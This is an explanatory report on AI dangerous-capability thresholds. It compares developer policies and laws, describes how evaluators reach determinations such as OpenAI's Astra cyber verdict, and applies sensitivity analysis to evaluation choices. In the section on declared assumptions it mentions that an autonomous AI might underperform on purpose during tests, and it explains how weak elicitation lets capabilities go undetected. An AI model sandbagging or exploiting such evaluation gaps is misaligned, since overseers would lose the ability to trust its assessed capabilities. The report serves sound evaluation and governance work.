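# Testing how far dangerous-capability thresholds for AI depend on their assumptions

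## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and what depends on it

A dangerous-capability threshold, or capability threshold, is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a developer or regulator requires a set response. The ability might be helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing the research that leads to the next generation of AI. The response might be tighter security around the model, filters on what users can get out of it, or a halt to training. Anthropic published a policy with such thresholds in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google in May 2024. Lawmakers in Europe and California have since made parts of this practice law.

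Somebody then has to judge whether a particular model has reached the level. The published verdict, called a *determination*, is that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that nobody can show that it has not. Each verdict depends on choices that could reasonably have been different, such as which tasks to set, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, how to mark its answers and what to compare the marks with. Any such choice or uncertain quantity is an *input factor*. Two methods from outside AI help to find the input factors that would change a verdict. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs of a calculation together and measures how much each contributes to the spread of results. Sensitivity auditing is a seven-rule checklist for the mathematical models that governments use to make policy, and it covers how the question is framed and how people use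 the answer, as well as the arithmetic.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A *risk threshold* limits expected harm, which is what people ultimately care about. It sets a level, defined by probability and severity, that nobody may exceed. Other industries use such thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Following the paper's pattern, a risk threshold for AI might cap the increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to do a given amount of economic damage.

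Nobody can yet estimate such likelihoods well. An aviation engineer can count past failures, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. Uncertain estimates are also easy to manipulate, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low one. Capabilities are easier to test, so Koessler and colleagues would have companies use the risk limit mainly to decide where to set the capability threshold. First, someone sets the tolerable risk, ideally regulators, whom they regard as the most legitimate party to do it. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a system's abilities to harm. They use it to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back under. That level becomes the capability threshold, and decisions about actual models rest mainly on it. Risk estimates should inform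 these decisions without settling them, and should count for more if they improve.

A risk threshold is useful even if it is too unreliable to base decisions on. A company that has stated in advance how much harm it will accept finds it harder to talk itself into accepting more once a finished model is waiting for release. Without a risk threshold, the company also has no stated reason for setting a capability threshold at a particular level.

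An example with made-up numbers shows what determines where a threshold is set. Suppose a regulator will accept at most 10 expected additional deaths a year from one type of AI-assisted attack, 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The acceptable rise in each group's chance of success is then 10 / (20 × 1,000), or 0.05 percentage points, and the threshold should be set at the capability that produces that rise. With 200 groups, the acceptable rise falls to 0.005 percentage points. If a threshold is worded only as "significantly help", readers can't tell whether its drafters assumed 20 groups or 200.

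### What the developers have written down

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and uses two levels, High and Critical. The table gives the main thresholds. The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, while the policy has only the longer descriptions.

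| Threshold | Operative words | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Filters on dangerous requests and answers, access controls for exempt users, constant testing for ways round the filters, protection against theft of the model |
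| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; proposals to policymakers for early detection |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubled rate of AI progress, plausibly owing in large part to automation | Logs of all critical development work, with AI searching them for threats; ambitious security research; outside review of risk reports |
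| OpenAI: High | The model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: Critical (cybersecurity) | The model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
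| Google: weapons and cyber "uplift" | Help to attackers that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable), approval before release, a recommended level of security |
| Google: AI research | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" through use of the model; at a higher level, full automation of any Google team that works on AI capabilities | The same, with stricter security and with checks on risky internal use |

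A zero-day exploit is a way of using a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets an earlier *alert threshold*, which indicates that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the critical level still looks distant and the risk acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Google also has lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches neither a critical nor a tracked level, Google considers it an acceptable risk for further development and release on that basis alone.

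Thresholds that look alike can classify the same model differently. For the automation of research, Anthropic's threshold covers the work of its entire research staff, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, while Google's covers the work of any one team, at "approximately comparable" cost. The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps attackers. Google compares against a world without generative AI, while Anthropic, for novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. A model might add little to what an attacker could do with a 2023 chatbot, but a good deal to what they could do with a search engine and a textbook.

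The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question behind the July change was whether the threshold would be crossed if overall progress held steady but would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Anthropic decided it would not. Someone who interpreted the threshold differently could reach the opposite verdict from the same data, and better testing would not resolve the disagreement.

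Crossing a threshold does not bind every developer equally. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For the CB-2 threshold, for example, it recommends security at about the fourth level of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, but its own plan does not promise that. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It did so for o3 and o4-mini, the first models under the 2025 framework, and OpenAI placed both below High in every category.

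A determination that a threshold has been met need not concern an existing model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

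### What the law counts

Legislators wanted a trigger that a developer can check before anyone has tested the model, and they chose the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show that they comply through the Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and their tests have to match the effort that realistic misusers would make.

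California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and they face civil penalties if they don't follow their own framework.

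Compute is used here as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, but one that developers can measure easily and forecast early. They would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny. A fixed compute cut-off doesn't account for better training methods, which produce more capability from the same compute, or for the software and computing power people add when they use the finished model. For models above the cut-off, both laws consider what the model can do, and they rely heavily on thresholds and tests that developers design themselves. No statute defines CB-2 or Critical, but a company's judgment about whether its model has reached them can affect whether it has complied with the law.

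### From a task attempt to a safeguard

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra, a model it was developing, had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The case shows how a company reaches such a decision. OpenAI's announcements leave out the test details, so the early steps below describe how such tests generally run.

Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities by having a model attempt tasks. In a typical cyber test, the task is to find and exploit a flaw in a sealed-off computer system. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators add a *scaffold*, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. They also set a *token budget*, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write on one task. The scaffold and token budget are part of *elicitation*, the effort to get the model's best performance, which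 also includes prompts, further training, repeated attempts and computing budget.

Elicitation matters because attackers will also try to draw out a model's abilities. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into this than its testers do, so it wants its tests to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try harder than Google. Testers' elicitation sometimes falls short for mundane reasons. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

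A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another language model, then decides whether each attempt counts as a success. For a break-in, a program can check whether the model retrieved a hidden string of characters, but for a plan to grow a pathogen, somebody has to read the plan and use judgement. Evaluators can combine the graded outcomes into a score in more than one way. A model that succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten scores about 10% if evaluators average its attempts. If they instead allow ten independent attempts and count the task as solved when at least one succeeds, the chance of a solution is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

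Evaluators then compare the score with a reference level, such as the success rate of human experts, an earlier model's result, or a mark they fixed beforehand as the point where concern begins. This is probably the weakest step in the sequence, because the score measures performance on test tasks, while the threshold concerns what a model could do in the real world. OpenAI's definition of Critical involves "many hardened real-world critical systems", and evaluators cannot attack working power grids to test whether a model meets it. Someone has to judge how far success on the test tasks would carry over to real systems.

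That is one reason developers also use other evidence. For biological threats, Anthropic has used expert probing, automated tests, and trials that measure how much a model improves people's work. For Astra, OpenAI relied on several days of evaluations and on expert assessments. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of capability. It had placed its previous models no higher than High. The announcement contains no scores, graders or token budgets, so an outsider cannot tell which part of the evidence was decisive or how close OpenAI came to the opposite conclusion.

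"Cannot rule out" makes sense only in the context of *rule-out tests*, in which a model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. If an attack requires a skill that the model cannot show even when evaluators push it hard, the model presumably cannot carry out the attack. A pass removes that reassurance but proves much less than a failure does, because the model may still lack other skills the attack needs.

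Anthropic relies on this kind of reasoning in its finding that Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier 2026 model, has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, most of the CB-2 determination depends on the model's failure to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when experts and non-experts probed it. The determination can be only as reliable as that probing, and Anthropic holds it "with some uncertainty". Such evidence also becomes harder to obtain as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out now took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

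OpenAI did not wait for certainty before applying safeguards to Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and extended automated monitoring to every use in which the model could operate tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and an indefinite hold on its largest planned run. A separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contributed to both, so the threshold was not the only cause. The monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it covered.

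On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The threshold sets conditions on release but does not forbid it. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

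## Step one: write the verdict down as a model and list its assumptions

OpenAI published its first verdict on Astra without the reasoning behind it. To test such a verdict, an analyst needs that reasoning written as a calculation that takes the results and assumptions and returns an answer. The analyst can then change an assumption and see whether the answer changes. If the developer hasn't published its calculation, outsiders have to reconstruct one, and they should say so, because the reconstruction is another assumption.

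### The margin and the verdict

Take a made-up cyber test of 100 tasks. The developer has decided beforehand that a model that solves half of them has crossed the threshold. Call the score S and the pass mark T. The calculation can return either of two outputs:

- the margin, M = S − T
- the verdict, V = 1 (crossed) if M ≥ 0, and V = 0 (not crossed) if M < 0

The score depends on the prompt, the scaffold, the token budget, the grader and other factors, so the margin does too: M = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ). Suppose the model scores 44% against a threshold of 50%, a margin of −6 points. A more lenient grader would add 3 points, and doubling the token budget would add 5. Neither change alone would alter the verdict, but if the effects are additive, both together would raise the margin to +2 and put the model over the threshold.

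The margin is the better output for finding out which assumptions matter at all. Scores of 49% and 4% give the same verdict, and if every combination of assumptions gives "not crossed", the verdict has no variation to explain. Only the margin then shows how close the model came to the threshold. For decisions, the verdict is the output to study, because a factor can move the margin a long way without changing the verdict. If the score runs from 70% to 95% depending on the scaffold, the model passes the 50% mark with any of them. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) uses the term "target sensitivity analysis" for measuring how much each factor influences whether a result falls in a critical region. As *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains, analysts apply the usual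 variance indices to the yes-or-no value instead of the raw output.

The model needs adjusting for some real determinations. A developer that wants "cannot rule out" as a possible verdict needs two pass marks, a low one below which it rules the capability out and a high one above which it declares a crossing. If an attack requires all of several skills, the margin is the smallest of their separate margins, M = min(S₁ − T₁, …, Sₙ − Tₙ), so better scores on the other skills don't change it. Where the evidence is mostly expert probing, as in Anthropic's CB-2 determination for Claude Mythos 5.1, there may be no useful score from which to calculate a margin, and the analyst has to work with the verdict and the list of assumptions.

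Writing the calculation down can expose an error that isn't visible in the test scores. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) place danger on a single scale and estimate an AI model's level as the highest at which any test succeeded. If the model's true level is y, the threshold is y\*, and tests detect ability at level u at a rate r(u), the chance that testing reveals a crossing is 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y\* to y. For a model one unit past the threshold, a constant rate of one per unit of danger would reveal the crossing in 63% of cases. In the other 37%, the developer would report in good faith that the model had not crossed. Bova and colleagues assume that tests above the model's true level always fail, so their estimate can only err by understating danger.

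For a risk threshold, the calculation has to continue from capability to harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. All four can depend on the difficulty of the hacking tasks the AI model can solve. The probability that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step of the attack, on the simplifying assumption that every step must succeed. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but publish them so that experts can identify exactly where they disagree.

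### Chance, unknown facts and choices

Input factors come in three kinds, and each needs different treatment. *Chance* covers whatever would vary if someone repeated the same test, such as which tasks evaluators drew and what the model did on a given run. *Unknown facts* have a true value that nobody has established, such as how long a task takes a skilled person or how competent the likely attackers are. *Analyst's choices*, such as the prompt, grader, token budget and set of weights, have no correct value that an experiment could discover, though some are easier to defend than others.

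Averaging over more tasks or runs reduces only the error from chance. In the made-up test, if a model solves about half the tasks, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 0.5 points with 10,000. But if two defensible graders give scores 8 points apart, that gap remains on the larger test. The larger test may mislead more, because it puts a narrower error bar around a score that the choice of grader has shifted. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found in both simulations and real data that conventional 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. More runs don't help with unknown facts either, which need a different kind of research, such as timing people on the tasks.

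Whether a factor counts as choice or chance can depend on the design of the test. The wording of a prompt is a choice if evaluators pick one prompt by hand, but if they sample from a defined set of equivalent wordings, it is chance, and Messing treats it that way. Whether the selection of tasks counts as chance depends on what the evaluators want to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. A capability threshold concerns the wider universe, so the error bar should account for the selection of tasks. How closely that universe resembles the systems an attacker would face is a further unknown fact.

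For assumptions that are choices, the evaluator should report a range of results. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018) defines a *hacking interval* as the range from the smallest to the largest result that an honest analyst could reach with reasonable methods. The interval doesn't use probabilities, which suits choices such as which grader to use, because nobody can say how probable it is that a given grader is the right one. It is often wider than the ordinary confidence interval. If the hacking interval for a margin includes zero, another reasonable evaluator could have published the opposite verdict.

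Readers of a finished report are unlikely to notice how far its verdict depends on its assumptions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed the same data in different ways and reached opposing conclusions. Even so, 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts.

### Setting the ranges

The easiest range to defend is the range of values evaluators have already used. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' published methods, shows that OpenAI reports 12 attempts per task in some cyber tests of GPT-5, while Google reports 10 to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once is 40% with 10 attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. This range is therefore wide enough to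 put many models above or below a pass mark, depending on the number of attempts.

Published evaluations may all allow too few attempts, so the upper end of the range should be the number a realistic attacker could afford. An attacker with $20,000 can make 2,000 attempts at $10 each. The right budget depends on which attackers the threshold is about. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of cyber-capable institutions, and a generous budget for an amateur would be trivial for such an institution.

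The usual method for estimating unknown facts is to ask experts in a structured way. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each quantity, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the extremes. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then answered again. One ransomware scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each expert. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. The spread also grew with the difficulty of the task the AI was assumed to have mastered, so the experts agreed least about the most capable models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the next step, which is to fit distributions to the experts' answers and draw random values from them to get a distribution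 for the overall risk.

If a range is too narrow, the verdict looks more robust than it is. In the extreme case, a factor held at one value contributes no variation and seems not to matter. If a range is too wide, the result covers every possible verdict, which is unhelpful. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) warns that extreme bounds can also considerably change how factors rank in importance. *Market Definition* (2024) quotes the economist Edward Leamer, who wanted assumptions to vary over a neighbourhood "wide enough to be credible" and the resulting inferences to be "narrow enough to be useful". Sometimes no range satisfies both conditions, and then the evidence doesn't settle the question.

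*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) recommends choosing ranges before running the analysis, then reporting results across the whole range, including where the conclusion changes. An analyst who sees the results first can easily pick a range that stops just short of that point. Reporting the point also lets readers who think the range is too wide or too narrow compare it with the values they find plausible.

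### Assumptions that evaluators should declare

Some assumptions have no range because they either hold or don't. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three that any reassuring test result for an existing model depends on. The first is that evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. The second is that the test tasks are necessary steps toward the dangerous result, so a model that fails them can't reach it by another route. The third is that the evaluators' elicitation was adequate.

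Forecasts about future models need counterparts of these three assumptions and four more. Warning-sign abilities must appear before the dangerous ones, and the gap must be long enough for someone to notice them. Evaluators must also track everything that makes models more capable, and must forecast accurately from it. Google's alert thresholds depend on the gap being long enough, because the alert comes too late if a model can go from below the alert threshold to the critical level between two assessments.

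Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions about existing models may be defensible for misuse, where evaluators have to match human attackers and can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. They currently see no clear way to defend the assumptions that elicitation is adequate and test tasks are valid for an AI that acts on its own, since it might find routes that no human thought of or underperform on purpose. They want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Together, these positions imply a halt for any system with serious autonomy risks, regardless of its test scores.

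A developer can reject that conclusion and still publish the list. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more graduated standard, in which the evidence required depends on how severe and reversible an error would be and on the feasible alternatives. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, already requires part of such a list. Under it, a developer must describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and must leave a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been.

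A follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right method. It cites GPT-4 Turbo, whose success rate at exploiting one class of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% with a new scaffold. For misuse, the paper accepts that an upper bound on what attackers could elicit would be enough, if evaluators were reliably better at elicitation than the attackers. That advantage largely disappears if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for download.

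We can tell from their argument which way a range should extend. Ability that the test missed can only raise the score, so its range starts at zero and goes up. A separate factor is how well success on test tasks carries over to real targets. Its range extends both ways, because real systems may be better defended than the test systems or may have openings that the test systems lacked. The yes-or-no assumptions act as switches in the calculation. For example, if the test tasks turn out not to be necessary steps, a rule-out verdict becomes "cannot rule out" however low the score is.

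### What a score measures

Before comparing a score with a threshold, evaluators have to decide what the score says about ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that most of them make this decision without stating it. They set out four theories from the testing of people:

| Theory | Result on question *i* | What the estimate means |
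|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ | Average success over the questions |
| Item response theory | σ(θ − bᵢ) + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ | One underlying ability, allowing for difficulty |
| Cognitive diagnostic model | f(α, Qᵢ) + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ | Mastery of separate skills |
| Bayesian network skill model | Pr(correct, given skills and graph) + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ | Mastery of skills that depend on one another |

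In every row, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the question's wording, and εᵢ is random error. In classical test theory, θᵢ is the true score on the question, and overall capability is the average of the θᵢ. In item response theory, θ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between them into a probability. In the diagnostic model, α lists the skills the model has, and Qᵢ lists the skills the question needs. The graph in the last row shows which skills depend on which.

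Suppose two models each answer half their questions correctly, one on questions of difficulty 0 and the other on questions of difficulty 2. Classical test theory gives both a score of 50%. Item response theory gives them abilities of 0 and 2, and predicts that the second model would answer 88% of the first model's questions correctly.

Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight sets of reasoning and language tasks, with several wordings of each question. Classical test theory and item response theory ranked the models in much the same order. But one model with equal accuracy on two sets of tasks received a lower ability estimate on the set with easier questions. Of the two skill-based theories, the network model gave markedly higher social-reasoning scores because it allowed for a lack of world knowledge as the cause of failures at recommending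 films. The diagnostic model could explain those failures only as poor social reasoning.

The same ambiguity could affect a determination in a biology test. A model that fails to fix a laboratory procedure may be unable to reason about experiments, or it may lack one fact that an attacker could look up. The experiment by Jo and Wilson shows that the analyst chooses the theory, and that evaluators can vary it without running the model again. It doesn't show how often a verdict would change, because it involved no dangerous capabilities or thresholds.

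### The list of factors

The table below lists the factors for a cyber test. Its ranges are illustrative, and evaluators would replace them with ranges set by the methods above. The last column matters because anyone who has the stored transcripts can re-analyse them with little effort, while new runs require access to the model and computing power.

| Factor | Kind | Plausible range | Stored transcripts or new runs? |
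|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks evaluators drew | Chance | Repeated random resampling of the task set | Stored |
| Variation between runs | Chance | Resampling of repeated attempts | Stored, if each task has several attempts |
| Time a skilled person needs per task | Unknown fact | Half to double the estimate | Stored |
| Attacker's skill and resources | Unknown fact | Amateur to organised criminal group | Stored for the risk calculation; new runs to test people working with the model |
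| Carry-over from test to real systems | Unknown fact | Experts' lowest to highest plausible values | Stored |
| Prompt and scaffold | Choice | Several equivalent wordings; the developer's scaffold and the best public one | New runs |
| Token budget | Choice | A quarter of the developer's budget, up to what the attacker could afford | Stored for smaller budgets, by cutting transcripts short; new runs for larger |
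| Attempts allowed per task | Choice | 1 to 50 | Stored, up to the number of attempts on file |
| Grader | Choice | Automatic check, human expert, two or more language models | Stored |
| Theory of capability and task weights | Choice | Plain average or item response theory; equal weights or weights by difficulty | Stored |
| Pass mark | Choice | 40% to 60% of tasks | Stored |

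## Step two: measure which assumptions move the verdict

With only two values for each of the eleven factors in that list, an evaluator could carry out the same test in 2,048 ways, and some may give the opposite verdict. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the result varies across these combinations. Sensitivity analysis divides that variation among the factors. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues complain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) that many researchers confuse the two. The uncertainty analysis should come first, because there has to be some variation to divide. A sensitivity analysis is *global* if it varies all the factors at once across their full ranges.

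### Why changing one factor at a time isn't enough

Take a made-up cyber test with three factors, each of which is 0 or 1:

Score = 40 + 6A + 4B + 14C + 8AC

A is 1 if evaluators use an improved prompt, B is 1 if they use a lenient grader, and C is 1 if they allow a large token budget. The model has crossed the threshold if it scores 60 or more. The last term means that the improved prompt helps more when the budget is large, perhaps because the prompt tells the model to check its work, which takes tokens.

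| Prompt (A) | Grader (B) | Budget (C) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Not crossed |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 46 | Not crossed |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 44 | Not crossed |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 54 | Not crossed |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | Not crossed |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 58 | Not crossed |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 68 | Crossed |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 72 | Crossed |

A one-at-a-time test starts from a baseline, here the first row, and changes one factor at a time. These tests give scores of 46, 44 and 54. An evaluator who stopped there could truthfully report that none of the changes tested altered the verdict, but combining the improved prompt with the large budget gives a score of 68.

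Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The 8AC term is an interaction in the score, but the verdict would follow the same pattern without it, because the prompt and the budget together would still bring the score to exactly 60, which is enough to cross the threshold. A pass mark creates interactions even when the score has none, because two changes can together close a gap that neither closes alone. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time testing for models known to be linear, but it isn't safe for a yes-or-no verdict even when the score is linear.

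The problem gets worse as the number of factors grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric proof, and Saltelli and colleagues put numbers to it. If each of three factors can take any value in a range, the possible combinations fill a cube. An analyst who moves only one factor away from the centre at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, and so stays inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball takes up about half the cube, but with ten factors the equivalent ball takes up only 0.25% of the space.

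One-at-a-time analysis is still popular. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that about a third used it. Its results are easy to interpret, and modellers often trust their baseline and don't want to go far from it. In a capability determination, the baseline is usually the developer's own set-up, and the analysis is meant to test assumptions far from it.

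### Two indices

The standard measures of a factor's influence are *Sobol' indices*, which are based on the variance of the output, V(Y). Below, E means an average, Xᵢ is the factor of interest, and X₋ᵢ is all the other factors. The factors have to be independent of one another.

The *first-order index* is the share of the variance that one factor explains by itself:

Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

To measure how much a factor affects the output on its own, we hold it at one value and average the output over every setting of the other factors. We repeat this for each of its other values, then divide the variance of these averages by the output's total variance. The result is the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if we knew the factor's true value.

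The *total-effect index* also includes the factor's interactions:

Tᵢ = E[V(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / V(Y)

The total-effect index Tᵢ is the share of the variance that factor i still causes when all the other factors are held fixed, averaged over all their settings. The difference between Tᵢ and the first-order index Sᵢ is the share that comes from interactions. If there are no interactions, the first-order indices add up to 1. Otherwise they add up to less than 1 and the total-effect indices add up to more, because an interaction counts towards every factor involved in it.

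A factor with a high first-order index is worth spending research money on. If a factor's total-effect index is zero, an analyst can fix it at any value in its range. A first-order index of zero doesn't justify that, because the factor may still matter through its interactions with others. In *sensobol*, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) describe a simple model of population growth in which the growth rate explains 3% of the variance alone but 76% with its interactions.

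Interactions may also explain some puzzling results from studies in which independent teams analyse the same data. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a well-known case in which the analytical choices the organisers had identified explained 2.6% of the variance in the teams' results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis that used Sobol' indices and traced most of the variation to interactions between choices.

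The indices for the three-factor test need only arithmetic. If each factor's values are equally likely, all eight rows of the table count equally, and the scores have an average of 54 and a variance of 114. Scores average 49 with the standard prompt and 59 with the improved one. Both averages are 5 points from 54, so their variance is 25, and the prompt's first-order index is 25/114, or 22%. The averages for the budget are 45 and 63, which gives an index of 81/114, or 71%. For the grader they are 52 and 56, which gives 4/114, or about 4%. The remaining 4% comes from the interaction between prompt and budget.

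We now replace each score with the verdict, which is 1 if the model crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The model crosses in two of the eight rows, so the probability p of a crossing is 1/4 and the variance of the verdict, p(1 − p), is 3/16. It never crosses with the standard prompt and crosses half the time with the improved one. The variance of those two averages, 0 and 1/2, is 1/16, so the prompt alone accounts for a third of the total variance. The budget alone accounts for another third. The grader accounts for none, because the model crosses a quarter of the time with either grader. The remaining third comes from the interaction between prompt and budget, and it counts toward both, so each has a total-effect index of 2/3.

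| Factor | Score: first-order | Score: total effect | Verdict: first-order | Verdict: total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (A) | 22% | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| Grader (B) | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Budget (C) | 71% | 75% | 33% | 67% |

The factors that move the score are not always those that move the verdict. Looking only at the score makes the prompt seem minor beside the budget, but a crossing needs both equally. The grader moves the score by 4 points in every row and never changes the verdict. When the model does cross the threshold, though, only the grader affects how far past it the model goes, because it accounts for the whole difference between scores of 68 and 72. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, call the analysis of what affects this margin conditional sensitivity analysis,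 to distinguish it from target sensitivity analysis.

Two rows in eight is the share of the listed test set-ups that lead to the verdict that the model is dangerous. That share would change if the evaluator listed other set-ups, so it is not a 25% probability that the model is dangerous.

### Estimating the indices from a sample

Eight runs settle everything in the three-factor test. But a token budget can take thousands of values, and so can an estimate of how well success carries over to real systems, so analysts usually have to work from a sample. The standard scheme has three steps:

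1. Draw two tables of N random combinations, with one row for each combination and one column for each of the k factors. The literature calls these tables matrices **A** and **B**. (The bold letters have nothing to do with the prompt A and the grader B.)
2. For each factor i, make a mixed matrix **AB**ᵢ, which is a copy of **A** with column i taken from **B**.
3. Run the test on every row of every matrix. With two original matrices and k mixed ones, that takes N(k + 2) runs.

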